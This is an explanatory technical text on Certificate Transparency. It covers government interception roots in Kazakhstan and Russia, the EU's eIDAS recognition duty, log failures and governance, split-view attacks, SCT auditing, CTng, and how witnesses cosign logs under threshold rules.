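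The roots with the last name have almost the same start time, on the morning of 28 February 2020. OONI took this as a sign that the government had made them in one batch so it could replace each root as browsers blocked it. Outsiders could compare the certificates because they are on crt.sh, the public search service that helped the jabber.ru investigators. The public record helped browser makers recognise a root after somebody had encountered it.

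OONI found that at least 14 domains were intercepted on 19 networks between 2021 and 2024. They included Russian and Kyrgyz news sites, a hacking magazine and Pinterest but, unlike the 2019 targets, no Google or Facebook services. The government maintained that it used the certificate only to block prohibited content, and this list fits that claim better than the 2019 one.

The interception system also relied on intermediate certificates that lasted only 75 days, and the operators let them expire. From November 2021 to August 2023, even people who had installed the root as instructed would have received an error. OONI speculated that the operators forgot to renew the certificates or that a renewal script failed. The error effectively blocked the site, and a government has little need for citizens to trust its root if it only wants to block sites.

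### Russia's national CA

Russia created its own CA for a more ordinary reason. After its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, foreign CAs including DigiCert and Sectigo revoked the certificates of Russian organisations or refused to issue new ones, as Böck reported in *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions*. Russian authorities advised people to install the new root or use a Russian browser, either Yandex Browser or Atom.

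An early certificate caused alarm on Mozilla's mailing list. In *Russia preparing for MitM* (2022), Ferdinand Vroom posted a certificate chain leading to the Ministry of Digital Development's root. Matthew Hardeman, who took the certificate to be for the bank VTB, asked whether VTB was among the sanctioned banks that had probably lost certificates from other CAs. If so, he suggested, the bank might have requested the new one itself. The certificate alone could not show whether it had, because a CA produces the same kind of file for a customer as for an interceptor.

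Chrome users who haven't installed the national root see a warning when they open a site that uses a national certificate. Yandex Browser accepts the national CA without any installation.

Russia keeps public records of these certificates. According to Yandex, a site's owner applies through Gosuslugi, the state's portal for public services, which checks that the applicant owns the domain and adds the domain to a public list or log before issuing the certificate. Yandex's *How to check for SSL/TLS site certificates* gives the address of a list of site names on the portal. If the list contains only names, an owner cannot check a certificate's key against it. The portal's operators can also edit a plain list without leaving a trace.

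Yandex runs a Certificate Transparency log, which is more robust. Yandex's *Certificate Transparency policy* describes the same Merkle tree and SCTs that other logs use. But in December 2024 and again in July 2026, Yandex stated that its browser currently accepted national certificates with a timestamp from Yandex's own log. This lacks the protection of Chrome's two-operator rule. Because Yandex runs both the browser and the log, it could issue a valid SCT and leave the certificate out of the tree that outsiders see, and no other log would reveal the omission.

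Open Technology Fund's *HTTPS Interception* (2025) describes Yandex Browser as state-controlled, which would put the CA, the log and the enforcement point within reach of one government. The study treats the browser's trust in the national CA as a precondition for interception, but this does not prove that Russia has used that trust to read traffic. A state that wanted only to keep its banks online would have needed much the same arrangement.

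A Russian user who avoids both the installed root and the domestic browsers may still depend on the national CA through other apps. Tolley, Morse and Crandall (2026), in *Beyond OS Trust Stores*, unpacked 1,394 Android apps from RuStore, a Russian app store, and searched them for certificates. They found the Russian root or its intermediate in 399 apps (28.6 per cent), including all 27 that they linked to Yandex by package name and 12 of 15 from the online shop Ozon.

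The certificate was concentrated in popular apps. Among the 100 most downloaded, apps that contained it accounted for 81.4 per cent of downloads. It often had the same file name in unrelated apps, in one case in 81 of them, which suggests that it came with shared software components. Many developers may have included it without specifically deciding to. Users would not see it in their phone's list of trusted certificates.

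Tolley and colleagues did not test what the apps did with the certificate while running. An app might use it for one server or not at all. Only 130 of the 399 apps named their own trusted certificates in Android's configuration file, although others could do so in their code. Konyukhov had earlier tested several popular Russian apps and found that they accepted certificates from the national CA. Tolley's team did not compare the apps with the versions in Google's shop, so they could not tell whether only the RuStore versions contained the certificate.

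Chromium's code includes Chrome's log check, but the check is off by default in other products built from Chromium. Google strongly advises the makers of those products to ask before turning it on, because a browser that cannot update its list of logs quickly would start to reject legitimate sites.

### The European Union's recognition duty

Article 45 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as eIDAS, set requirements for "qualified" website certificates and allowed the Commission to name standards for them. The revised regulation obliged browsers to recognise these certificates. National authorities supervise the CAs that issue them, which are called qualified trust service providers.

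Critics objected that the draft would remove browser makers' power to refuse a CA. According to TechSpot's *Europe's eIDAS 2.0*, EFF argued that browsers would have to trust these certificates no matter what, because EU rules, rather than the browser makers, approved them. In a post about Russia's national CA, EFF grouped the proposal with Kazakhstan's root as a dangerous template for other governments. Mozilla also complained that the certificates were a return to extended validation, which browsers once marked with a green address bar.

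Kazakhstan's CA existed to impersonate other people's websites, whereas a European provider that did so would break its own rules. But browsers would trust either one for reasons that browser makers had not chosen. Fina, the Croatian CA behind the false certificates for 1.1.1.1, is a European provider of this kind. Its mistakes did not affect Chrome and Firefox only because their makers had never included it among their trusted CAs.

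According to *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web*, a post on Bozho's tech blog, supporters wanted to make sure that browsers recognised certificates issued under European law. There is a reasonable case for this, because Symantec had no independent body to appeal to when Google decided its penalty, and a public authority that supervises CAs offers one. That doesn't mean a browser maker should have to wait for that authority before protecting its users.

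Article 45a, a separate provision of the adopted regulation, covers browser makers' own security measures. For Certificate Transparency, the important questions are whether a browser may still reject a recognised certificate that has no SCTs, and how quickly it may stop trusting a provider that has failed.

The Commission began settling the technical details in 2025. It published a draft on 4 September and took comments until 2 October, according to *eIDAS-forordningen*, a page on the Norwegian EU-legislation site Europalov. *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, suggested introducing logging for these certificates once Europe had its own Certificate Transparency infrastructure and standards, which means recognition could arrive years before logging. The paper also argued that providers should not have to belong to browsers'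 root stores, and that the rules should cover certificates that payment services use outside browsers.

The European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* on 16 December 2025. It sets the reference standards for qualified website certificates, and the standards apply from 6 January 2027, according to the copy of the text in *eIDAS*, a page by the software company iGrant.io. As of October 2026, European providers and browser makers have three months before the standards take effect.

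### Logs, browsers and the choice of software

None of these governments had to tamper with a public log. In Kazakhstan the logs were irrelevant. Protection came from the browsers, which responded slowly in 2019 and more quickly in 2020, and it depended on people using software whose makers the government could not command. Even then, the government could cut off any site whose traffic it could not read, because users could not choose another network.

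Russia has a log and a browser that checks for SCTs, but the same company owns both. People can still install Firefox or Chrome, though they will see warnings on sites that use national certificates. Switching browsers also does not affect the certificates inside their apps.

The European duty to recognise certain providers applies to every browser, so switching browsers would not help a user who distrusted a particular provider. Logging would then matter a great deal, because outsiders can spot a false certificate from such a provider only if the certificate is public. Kazakhstan's and Russia's CAs operate outside the browsers' rules, but the European providers could still have to log their certificates if the Commission or the browser makers insist on it.

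## Failures of the logs and of the companies that oversee them

If a European provider issued a false certificate, the certificate's log entry would help only if the log's operator showed it to the people looking for it. Certificate Transparency's designers wanted a system in which nobody had to trust any single party, including log operators. The version used in browsers still depends on honest operators and on the browser makers who choose them.

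### Two histories from one log

Suppose an attacker has a false certificate for example.org and controls a log's signing key. The log has four entries, d0 to d3, and all its readers hold the same checkpoint, whose root is k. The operator extends the log in two ways.

| | Shown to monitors | Shown to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| First four entries | d0 to d3 | d0 to d3 |
| New entries | d4, d5, d6 | d4, d5, false certificate |
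| Signed checkpoint | size 7, root R | size 7, root R′ |

A cautious victim might ask the log for an inclusion proof, which consists of two hashes, i (covering d4 and d5) and k. The victim hashes the false certificate, combines the result with i and then with k, and gets R′, which matches the checkpoint. A consistency proof from four entries to seven also succeeds, because the first four entries are unchanged. The monitor's proofs succeed too, using d6 and R.

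The deception can be detected only if somebody compares the two checkpoints, which have the same size but different roots. The operator therefore has to prevent the victim and the monitors from ever exchanging checkpoints. No consistency proof can connect R′ to any later checkpoint in the monitors' tree, so the victim's checkpoint would expose the log even if it reached a monitor months later.

An attacker does not need to go to this trouble with today's browsers. Chrome never requests a proof, so the operator can sign an SCT and leave the certificate out of every tree. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* calls this an omission attack. Monitors will miss it unless they learn of the SCT some other way.

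### Requiring more than one log

Browser makers mainly rely on redundancy. Under Chrome's two-operator rule, an attacker needs the help of both operators, or their keys. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the NDSS security conference, points out that the CA chooses which accepted logs to use, so a dishonest CA can pick the two it finds easiest to corrupt. Deployed systems tolerate at most two dishonest logs because each extra log makes certificates larger and gives everyone more entries to process.

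Until April 2022, Chrome required one SCT from a Google log, which gave Google more certainty. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that if other operators colluded to hide a certificate, Google would still have it in its own log. But the requirement made other CAs depend on Google when issuing certificates. Let’s Encrypt's *2018.11.30 Production Google CT Log Submission Failures* (2018) describes an hour in which some certificate requests failed because the CA could not get an SCT from Google. About 20 per cent of requests at its main data centre were failing when staff received the alert. They concluded that Google was blocking their range of internet addresses and switched to another data centre.

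### Gossip

The original standard expected readers to expose split views by exchanging checkpoints (gossiping). Ordinary browsers can contribute little because they receive SCTs, not checkpoints, and sharing SCTs raises the same privacy problem as auditing them.

Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip*, proposed that routers and switches, rather than browsers, collect the data that logs send unencrypted and periodically check that the logs are consistent. From 20 days of measurements representing clients in 3,500 networks and 40 per cent of the older internet address space (IPv4), they concluded that the system would give significant protection against split views even if network operators adopted it gradually. Their software ran at 10 gigabits per second. But it could check only unencrypted data, and it needed network operators to volunteer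 for work that mostly benefits others.

In 2026 Kong and colleagues reported that nobody had standardised or deployed any gossip protocol for Certificate Transparency, and that these protocols become harder to run as more participants join. Witness cosigning avoids part of this difficulty by having a few outside parties compare checkpoints in advance.

### Chrome's audits of SCTs

Google instead has Chrome check a sample of the SCTs it encounters. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022), a survey by Google staff of auditing methods, divides the task into two steps. The browser first finds out whether a certificate is in the log and, if it is missing, reports it to somebody who can act. Both steps can reveal a user's browsing history.

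Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns about dangerous sites, offers a partial model. The browser hashes a web address and sends only the beginning of the hash. The service returns every listed hash that begins the same way, and the browser checks them for an exact match. Google learns only that the user visited one of a group of possible addresses, a property called k-anonymity, where k is the size of the group.

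Safe Browsing can also spare most users the query, because a browser can store a compressed copy of the short list of dangerous sites. A log audit checks whether a certificate is missing from a list of billions, which is too long to store on a phone. Meiklejohn and colleagues also found that many proposals covered how to ask about a certificate privately but not how to report a missing one. This gap is serious because a user who reports a missing certificate may be the victim of an attack and has to disclose the site involved.

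According to Hardenize, Chrome began auditing in March 2021, at first only for users who already shared browsing data with Google. Kong and colleagues described a broader system in which Chrome audits a small proportion of SCTs by default, using k-anonymous lookups. Google can identify the certificate only if it has no record of the SCT, or if the user has turned on the "enhanced" version of Safe Browsing, which shares more data. Safari does no such auditing.

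Kong and colleagues did not say what proportion of connections Chrome audits, but a hypothetical rate shows how much the scale of an attack matters. The attack on Iranian Gmail users produced 654,313 status checks. If Chrome audited one connection in 10,000, that many connections would lead to about 65 audits, while an attacker who used a false certificate for only ten connections would have a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding an audit. Kong and colleagues considered it infeasible to audit every SCT this way.

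The audits also compare SCTs with Google's own copy of the logs. A log operator who showed the false certificate to Google but hid it from everyone else would pass the audit, and the domain's owner would receive no alert.

### Monitors that sign together

CTng, the system that Kong and colleagues designed, makes browsers rely on monitors as a group. It works as follows:

1. The CA sends a precertificate to a single log. At the end of a fixed period, the log builds a small Merkle tree of that period's submissions and signs a checkpoint. It returns an inclusion proof, and the CA puts this in the certificate in place of SCTs.
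2. The log sends the checkpoint and the precertificates to all the monitors. Each monitor forwards the checkpoint to the others and waits long enough for a conflicting one to arrive.
3. If there is no conflict and the precertificates produce the right root, the monitor signs with its share of a common key. If the system is to tolerate f dishonest monitors, f + 1 of them must sign, so at least one signer is honest.
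4. Browsers download the jointly signed checkpoints once per period. When a user visits a site, the browser checks the certificate's inclusion proof against the stored checkpoint without contacting anyone.

Conflicting checkpoints expose a split view, and if a log sends nothing, f + 1 monitors can jointly accuse it. Omitting a certificate from a log also fails, because a certificate does not work without a valid proof. The design assumes at least 2f + 1 monitors and a reliable network between the honest ones. An attacker may control any number of CAs and logs, but the system will stop issuing certificates if no log is honest. The monitors handle lists of revoked certificates in the same way.

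The researchers tested a prototype on virtual machines with eight logs, 32 monitors and 400,000 certificates an hour, slightly more than the world's CAs issued at the end of 2024. The monitors took 32.77 seconds to agree when up to three of them could be dishonest. Tripling the number of certificates raised this to 77.04 seconds. With the original number of certificates, allowing up to eight dishonest monitors raised the time to 67.11 seconds, or to 34.51 seconds if the logs split the data into coded pieces so that no monitor had to receive all of it from a log.

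These results show that the computation is manageable, but the prototype used random strings instead of real certificates, and the monitors were not spread around the world. The researchers also left a complete formal proof of security for future work.

Longer periods reduce what browsers download but delay new certificates. The prototype's baseline period was ten minutes, while the estimate that browsers would download only 249 kilobytes a day, including revocations, assumed a period of a full day. A new certificate can take up to two periods, plus some network delay, before every browser accepts it, so with daily periods a website might have to wait two days. Someone would also have to decide who the monitors are and who receives a share of the key, a power much like the one browser makers now have over logs.

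### The log that was two hours late

Accidents have troubled logs more than attacks have. An early one involved Google's own log Aviator, which normally added certificates in about an hour and a half. On 16 October 2016 the delay reached 26.2 hours, past the 24-hour limit. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, reported that Google's automated monitoring had found the problem. Some large submitters had sent certificates faster than the log could process them, and its protection against flooding had not switched on.

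Five successive checkpoints included entries that had missed their deadline, about 182,500 in all, judging by the positions in Hadfield's report. To reduce the backlog, Google's engineers stopped accepting precertificates for an hour and final certificates for almost five hours, without announcing it.

In the discussion that followed, Ryan Sleevi of Google noted that the delay could have hidden a false certificate for only 2.2 hours longer than the rules allowed. Tom Ritter thought that removing logs for a single mistake would discourage organisations from running them. Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, argued that nobody could always comply, because a CA could submit valid certificates fast enough that a log had to either fall behind or turn some away, and both broke the rules. Sleevi replied that a log could refuse submissions as long as it stayed available 99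 per cent of the time. Rob Stradling of the CA Comodo asked who could comply with the CT Policy if Google could not.

In *Concluding the Aviator Discussion*, Sleevi (2016) announced on 14 November that Chrome would not disqualify Google's Aviator log. Chrome had also kept logs run by Venafi, DigiCert and Symantec after incidents. Sleevi contrasted a missed deadline with a split view, which he called unforgivable. Google's log team still agreed to close Aviator because some people would suspect Google of favouring its own log.

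Under the timetable Paul (2016) posted for Google, Aviator would stop accepting certificates on 29 November, keep signing for another 24 hours so that every promise fell due, and then publish a final checkpoint. Anyone with a copy of the entries could check an SCT from Aviator against that checkpoint. If an SCT had no matching entry, Chrome would treat the missing entry as a split view and disqualify the log at once.

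### The log whose key was exposed

On 2 May 2020 an intruder broke into DigiCert's log CT2 through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. DigiCert discovered it the next day. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, told other operators that the intruder had reached the key the log used to sign SCTs, but apparently had not realised it and was using the servers for something else. He said every SCT issued after the break-in was suspect, and DigiCert stopped accepting new certificates. In a public statement, DigiCert (2020) said more cautiously that the key "may have been exposed".

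Someone with the log's private key could sign an SCT for any certificate without adding it to the log, and could give the SCT an earlier date. Chrome retired the log instead of rejecting all its SCTs, so certificates with SCTs from before the retirement still worked. O'Brien (2020) explained in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome cannot distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour, and that its policy allows for this by requiring several SCTs. Böck similarly wrote in *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised* that a certificate always has a second SCT from an unaffected log.

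However, an attacker with CT2's key could have forged one of the two SCTs and dated it before the log's retirement. The two-SCT rule would then have stopped that attacker only if the log that supplied the other SCT was honest.

### One flipped bit

DigiCert also ran Yeti 2022, a log for certificates expiring in 2022. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter, which Andrew Ayer runs, found that the log's first 65,569,149 entries did not produce the root in its checkpoint. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the fault to entry 65,562,066. DigiCert reported that a bit had changed before the log signed the checkpoint. Ayer computed the entry's correct hash, flipped each bit of that hash in turn, and found that one flip gave the hash the log had used. The likely cause was a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

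DigiCert could not repair the log. Constructing another certificate that matched the wrong hash is infeasible. DigiCert also could not sign a corrected checkpoint of the same size, because two checkpoints of the same size with different roots are what a split view produces. It made the log read-only, and browser makers prepared to retire it.

Ayer counted seven earlier log failures, none of which had affected web users, because certificates carry SCTs from more than one log. He thought website operators' inability to replace certificates quickly when a CA failed was a larger problem. In a later talk, he said that the checks were intended to catch malicious logs but that in practice innocent mistakes had broken logs, sometimes beyond repair.

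The strict rules that catch a dishonest operator therefore also force a log to retire over one faulty memory chip. Sleevi wanted retirement to be routine and carry no stigma. Ritter disagreed, because an organisation that has paid for a log and then loses it has little reason to build another.

### Who runs the logs

Few organisations run logs that browsers accept. Meiklejohn and colleagues listed all of Chrome's usable logs on 23 February 2022.

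| Operator | Entries in usable logs, millions |
|---|---|
| Google | 7,640 |
| Sectigo | 807 |
| Cloudflare | 798 |
| DigiCert | 649 |
| Let's Encrypt | 629 |
| TrustAsia | 2 |

Google held almost three quarters of the entries, many of which were duplicates of certificates in other logs. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, September 2025) names the five largest operators in this table as still holding most of the world's certificates. All of them except Cloudflare also run public CAs, and those CAs can often get one of their SCTs from their own operator's log.

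Ristić called the logs an issuance bottleneck because CAs need SCTs from them, and he asked whether anyone was prepared to defend the logs against a deliberate attack. From March 2029, certificates will last at most 47 days, a change he expected to at least double the number of log entries.

Cheaper logs may help by giving CAs more choice. Tuscolo, the first static log, costs about 10,000 dollars a year to run, according to its designer. Its operator, Geomys, and the small company IPng Networks have joined the established operators. Browser makers would still decide which logs to accept.

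### Who decides which logs count

According to Acer, Google's security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours. One engineer investigates, checks whether Google's own monitor is at fault, contacts the log's operator if necessary, and brings the matter to a public mailing list. Google may then retire the log. Because Google runs logs itself, it also judges its own mistakes, which is why it closed Aviator even though Chrome had found that closing it was unnecessary.

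During the Aviator discussion, Peter Bowen complained that Chrome had published a policy without the threat model behind it. He thought this left outsiders unable to tell the purpose of disqualifying a log whose operator could apply again. Sleevi answered that Google had described the threats on the mailing list several times, and that an operator who reapplied would at least need a new key. He later conceded that the reasons were not clear to everyone and announced a meeting with operators and other browser makers.

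MerkleMap, which runs a monitoring service, accuses Google in *Static Certificate Transparency* of using Chrome's market position to promote static logs without review by a standards body such as the IETF. The company also says that it privately reported weaknesses in Sunlight, a program for running static logs, and that Sunlight's author forwarded the report to a public list. It says Google banned its staff when they tried to reply there.

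MerkleMap has a commercial interest in this dispute, since it would have to adapt its service to the new format. It also disputes Let's Encrypt's costs, estimating that storing 20 terabytes on Amazon's database service would cost only 27,600 dollars a year. That figure leaves out computing and traffic, though MerkleMap argues that even with generous allowances for these, the total would stay below a million dollars. Its objection to the process is harder to dismiss, because although Google discussed static logs in public and gave monitors time to prepare, it had the final decision on whether Chrome would accept them.

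### A frozen list and two logs with public keys

Google's control over the list of accepted logs also affected programs it did not make. Some app developers, against Google's terms, used software that downloaded Chrome's list and rejected certificates without SCTs from the logs on it. The list changes constantly as logs close and open, and several of Google's updates caused these apps to fail. DeBlasio (2026), in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, announced on 22 January that Google would separate Chrome's use of the list from these apps' use, because the failures threatened its ability to update Chrome safely.

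Google froze the lists it sends to these apps instead of withdrawing them, because an earlier attempt to shut down an old version had caused significant breakage, according to Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists*. The frozen lists receive no new logs, and the logs already on them will close over time. From 2027, developers will no longer be able to get enough SCTs from those logs for new certificates, with the exact date depending on the version of the list.

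For apps that users do not update in time, Google added two "mimics", an idea from Stradling, now at Sectigo. A mimic is a pair of keys that does not belong to a real log. Google published the private keys, so any developer or attacker can sign the SCTs an app requires. Google acknowledged that any certificate can now pass these apps' checks without being in a log, and that the apps' users get none of Certificate Transparency's protection.

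Google also planned to break the apps to warn developers it could not reach. On occasions between July and November 2026, the frozen lists would contain only the mimics for up to four hours at a time. Google advised developers to drop their own checks and rely on the operating system, which does the checking on Apple devices and can do so from Android 16 onwards. Apps that followed this advice would have no such checks on older Android phones.

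Since April 2026, Google's server has sent either a live or a frozen version of the list from the same address, depending on which program appears to be asking. DeBlasio said Google was still adjusting how it identified those programs. This resembles a split view, but Google announced it in advance and showed how anyone could request the frozen version and compare it with the live one.

Google has a good reason to control Chrome's list of logs, since it must be able to remove a failed log without waiting for thousands of app developers to act. Apple keeps a separate list and can accept a log that Google rejects, but such a log is of little use to CAs, which want their certificates to work in both Chrome and Safari.

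## How witnesses cosign a log

Gossip and Chrome's audits look for a dishonest log after a browser has already accepted the certificate. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) argued in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that this is too late for the people most at risk. An attacker who holds the keys of one CA and two logs can show a victim a false certificate with valid SCTs, then use the connection to install software that disables later checks. If the attacker also controls the victim's internet access, as Kazakhstan's government did, it can block every honest log and auditor the victim's browser might contact. The evidence then stays hidden unless the victim moves to another network.

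Syta and colleagues proposed having outside witnesses check a statement before anyone relies on it. An authority, such as a CA or a log, sends each statement it wants to sign to a group of witnesses and attaches their signatures, called cosignatures, to its own. The user's software rejects a statement with too few cosignatures. To check them, the software needs only the witnesses' public keys, which it can receive along with its list of trusted authorities. It doesn't have to contact anyone, so a hostile network cannot interfere with the check and no log learns which site the user is visiting.

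A thief who has the authority's key must either also steal enough witnesses' keys or show the false statement to an honest witness, who may publish it. Syta and colleagues expected this to deter attackers who depend on secrecy, even if the witnesses could not tell that the statement was false.

### Signing with thousands of witnesses

The proposal came with a protocol, CoSi, that combines the signatures of thousands of witnesses into one short signature. It uses a mathematical group, a set of values that can be multiplied together, with a fixed starting value G. Computing G^x from a secret number x is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover x from G^x. Witness i keeps x_i secret and publishes X_i = G^(x_i). The joint public key X is the product of all the X_i.

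The authority arranges the witnesses in a tree, so that each passes messages to a few others below it. A signing round has four phases:

1. The authority announces the round, and the message travels down the tree.
2. Each witness picks a random number v_i and computes V_i = G^v_i. On the way back up, each witness multiplies its value by those it received from below, so the authority ends up with V, the product of them all.
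3. The authority hashes V together with the statement S to get c = H(V || S), and sends c and S down the tree.
4. Each witness that agrees to sign computes r_i = v_i − c·x_i. The witnesses add these up on the way back, and the authority receives the sum r.

The collective signature is the pair (c, r). To check it, the user's software computes G^r · X^c. The secret keys cancel out, leaving V. The software then hashes V with S and compares the result with c. This takes one calculation however many witnesses signed.

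Each witness must first prove that it knows the secret key behind its public key. Otherwise a dishonest witness could choose a public key that cancels out another witness's, and so appear to sign for that witness. If some witnesses are offline, the signature records which ones, and the software leaves their keys out of the combined key X. This record takes at most one bit per witness, or 1,024 bytes for 8,192 witnesses, on top of a 64-byte signature.

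Syta and colleagues tested CoSi on 32 computers that ran up to 33,825 simulated witnesses, with an artificial delay of 200 milliseconds for a round trip between any two. A round with 8,192 witnesses took slightly over two seconds on average and always under three. Collecting separate signatures was faster for small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. These measurements show that the computation and messaging are fast enough, but one research team ran every witness, and finding thousands of independent organisations to run them would be much harder. Cryptographers have since shown how to forge signatures in this scheme when an attacker can open many signing rounds at once.

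The team also added CoSi to Google's Certificate Transparency log software, which took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work. The log attached the collective signature to its checkpoints. Browsers would not have benefited directly, because they check SCTs and do not receive checkpoints. Running a signing round for every SCT could have created too much overhead for a busy log.

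### What a witness does today

Current witnesses use a simpler method, in which each signs separately and the log collects the signatures. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from the community project C2SP, describes the exchange. For each log it serves, a witness needs only the log's public key and the last checkpoint it cosigned. Suppose it last cosigned a log at four entries, with root k, and the log has now grown to seven.

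1. The log sends the old size (four), a consistency proof and its new signed checkpoint.
2. The witness checks that it knows this log and that the log's signature is valid.
3. It compares the old size with the size it has stored. If they differ, it rejects the request and returns its own number, so that the log can try again with the right proof.
4. It checks the consistency proof from its stored root to the new one. If the size has not changed, the two roots must be identical.
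5. It replaces the stored checkpoint with the new one.
6. It signs the new checkpoint together with the current time and returns the cosignature.

The log repeats this with its other witnesses and publishes the checkpoint with all the cosignatures. A proof may contain at most 63 hashes, about two kilobytes, and the witness never downloads an entry, so a small organisation can witness many logs.

If an operator tries to create a split view, an honest witness that has signed one seven-entry tree will refuse to sign the other at step 4. It may keep the rejected request as evidence against the log.

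A witness must carry out steps 3 to 5 as a single operation. Suppose it doesn't, and two requests arrive together, one for seven entries and one for nine. The witness checks both against its stored size of four. It stores nine and signs, then finishes the slower request, stores seven and signs that too. Its stored checkpoint no longer covers entries eight and nine, so the log could now get its signature on a different version of them. The witness must also save the checkpoint before it replies. If it replied first, a crash before saving could leave it with no record of a signature it had already given.

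### What a cosignature asserts

Under C2SP's *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness that adds a timestamped cosignature to a checkpoint states only that, at the given time, the largest consistent tree it had seen from the log had the checkpoint's root. The statement does not cover any additional lines the log put in the checkpoint.

A cosignature does not show that a log's entries are true. If DigiNotar had kept a witnessed log, the witnesses would have cosigned it with all 531 rogue certificates in it. They would have refused to sign after the intruder deleted an entry covered by an earlier cosignature, but they would not have noticed the eight hours during which DigiNotar's server recorded nothing.

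The statement also doesn't cover the time before the witness's first contact with the log. At first contact the old size is zero and the proof is empty, so the witness accepts whatever tree the log presents. An operator could rewrite the log the day before a new witness joins and still get a valid cosignature. A witness also can't check whether anyone can read the entries, since it handles only hashes.

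A witness operator may state publicly that its cosignature also means it has mirrored the log or checked the entries in some way. Syta and colleagues suggested that witnesses could give two signatures, one for having seen a statement and another for having validated it. A witness to a software update might give the first signature at once and the second hours later, after building the program from source code and comparing the results.

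### How many witnesses must sign

Suppose there are n witnesses and a user's software requires cosignatures from t of them. To show two conflicting histories, an operator needs t signatures on each, or 2t in total. Only n witnesses exist, so at least 2t − n must have signed both. An honest witness never does that, so those witnesses must be dishonest or have lost control of their keys.

If a log has ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, an operator needs 14 signatures to get two conflicting histories cosigned, so at least four witnesses must sign both. Honest witnesses sign only one, so those four must be dishonest. Four dishonest witnesses are enough if three of the six honest witnesses sign one history and the other three sign the other.

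The same threshold also determines how many witnesses can fail before the log comes to a halt.

| Signatures required out of 10 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that may be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

A threshold of half the witnesses or fewer is unsafe even if every witness is honest. With ten witnesses and t = 5, an operator can send one history to witnesses 1 to 5 and a different one to witnesses 6 to 10. Each witness sees a log that only grows, so it signs, and both histories reach the threshold.

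Requiring signatures from seven of ten witnesses is the usual compromise, because it tolerates three witnesses that cheat and three that fail. A witness that refuses to sign has the same effect as one that is offline, so the log can tolerate only three of the two kinds combined. In general, according to Syta and colleagues, a log needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses to withstand f faulty ones, and users should require 2f + 1 signatures. A log with 3,001 witnesses could therefore withstand a conspiracy of up to 1,000 of them.

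They also describe a weaker requirement of f + 1 signatures, which guarantees that at least one honest witness saw the statement. With three faulty witnesses out of ten, four signatures would be enough. But this guarantee helps only if the honest witness publishes what it signed or somebody compares its records with those of other witnesses. The C2SP protocol allows a witness to keep only the latest checkpoint.

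### Monitors need cosignatures too

The threshold protects users only if the monitors check the same witnesses' signatures. If monitors accept a checkpoint without cosignatures, the log can give them a different one. If users rely on one set of witnesses and monitors on an entirely separate set, the log can show each set a different history.

Users and monitors can have different thresholds. If users require signatures from *a* of the *n* witnesses and monitors require *b*, the two groups of signers share at least *a* + *b* − *n* witnesses. Software on small devices could therefore accept four signatures out of ten if monitors insisted on all ten, because four witnesses would still have to cheat. But a single offline witness would then leave the monitors without a valid checkpoint.

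Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a design note from a project that builds logs for software signatures, described another way to deceive a monitor. The log keeps giving the monitor an old checkpoint, or gives it new ones very slowly. Meanwhile the witnesses cosign later checkpoints, and a user accepts a malicious entry that the monitor has not yet seen. The log and the witnesses have signed nothing false, so there is no misconduct to prove afterwards.

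The note proposed putting a time in the checkpoint for witnesses to verify. Today's cosignatures contain the time of signing, and a monitor can reject any older than, for example, a day. An honest witness that has signed a larger tree will not sign a smaller one again, so the log cannot simply have the old checkpoint signed again. In the seven-of-ten case, seven witnesses have already signed the checkpoint with the malicious entry. Only the other three could honestly sign the older one, so the log would again need four dishonest witnesses to hide the entry from the monitor for more than a day.

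*Transparency Log Witness Protocol* does not yet specify how monitors should obtain cosignatures. It notes that monitors may need more cosignatures than users do and that some logs may not be able to collect them.

### Witnesses that fail together

This arithmetic treats each witness as a separate party. If four of ten witnesses are in one country or have one owner, a single court order could make them sign a second history or stop them from signing. Four that run the same program could all fail after one faulty update or lose their stored checkpoints because of the same bug. DigiNotar's eight CA servers had the same weakness because they shared an administrator's password.

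In a seven-of-ten arrangement, no more than three witnesses should be in the same country, be run by the same company or use the same software. Meeting all three limits at once is difficult, particularly the software limit, because few witness programs exist.

Syta and colleagues suggested dividing witnesses into regions, each with its own threshold, and requiring a certain number of regions to approve. With four regions and a requirement of three, an attacker would have to corrupt two whole regions (2 × 3 − 4 = 2). A region with a hundred witnesses would have no more influence than a region with four, so a country could not gain influence by setting up more witnesses.

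They also considered a device manufacturer that fears its witnesses might refuse to sign a legitimate update, perhaps to extort money. Its devices could require many cosignatures for automatic updates but few or none when the owner unlocks the device and installs an update by hand. The manufacturer could then still release updates without the witnesses, but an attacker could use manual installation to avoid them too. Kazakhstan's government got phone owners to install its root certificate by hand, and could ask them to install an update the same way.

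### Witnesses in use

The first substantial group of witnesses ran a program called OmniWitness. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, an undated transparency.dev post about the work of Google's TrustFabric team, lists the logs it covered, including the Go checksum database, which records hashes of packages for the programming language Go, and logs for Android system software, computer firmware and the signing service Sigstore. The volunteers who ran it had trouble keeping their software and lists of logs up to date.

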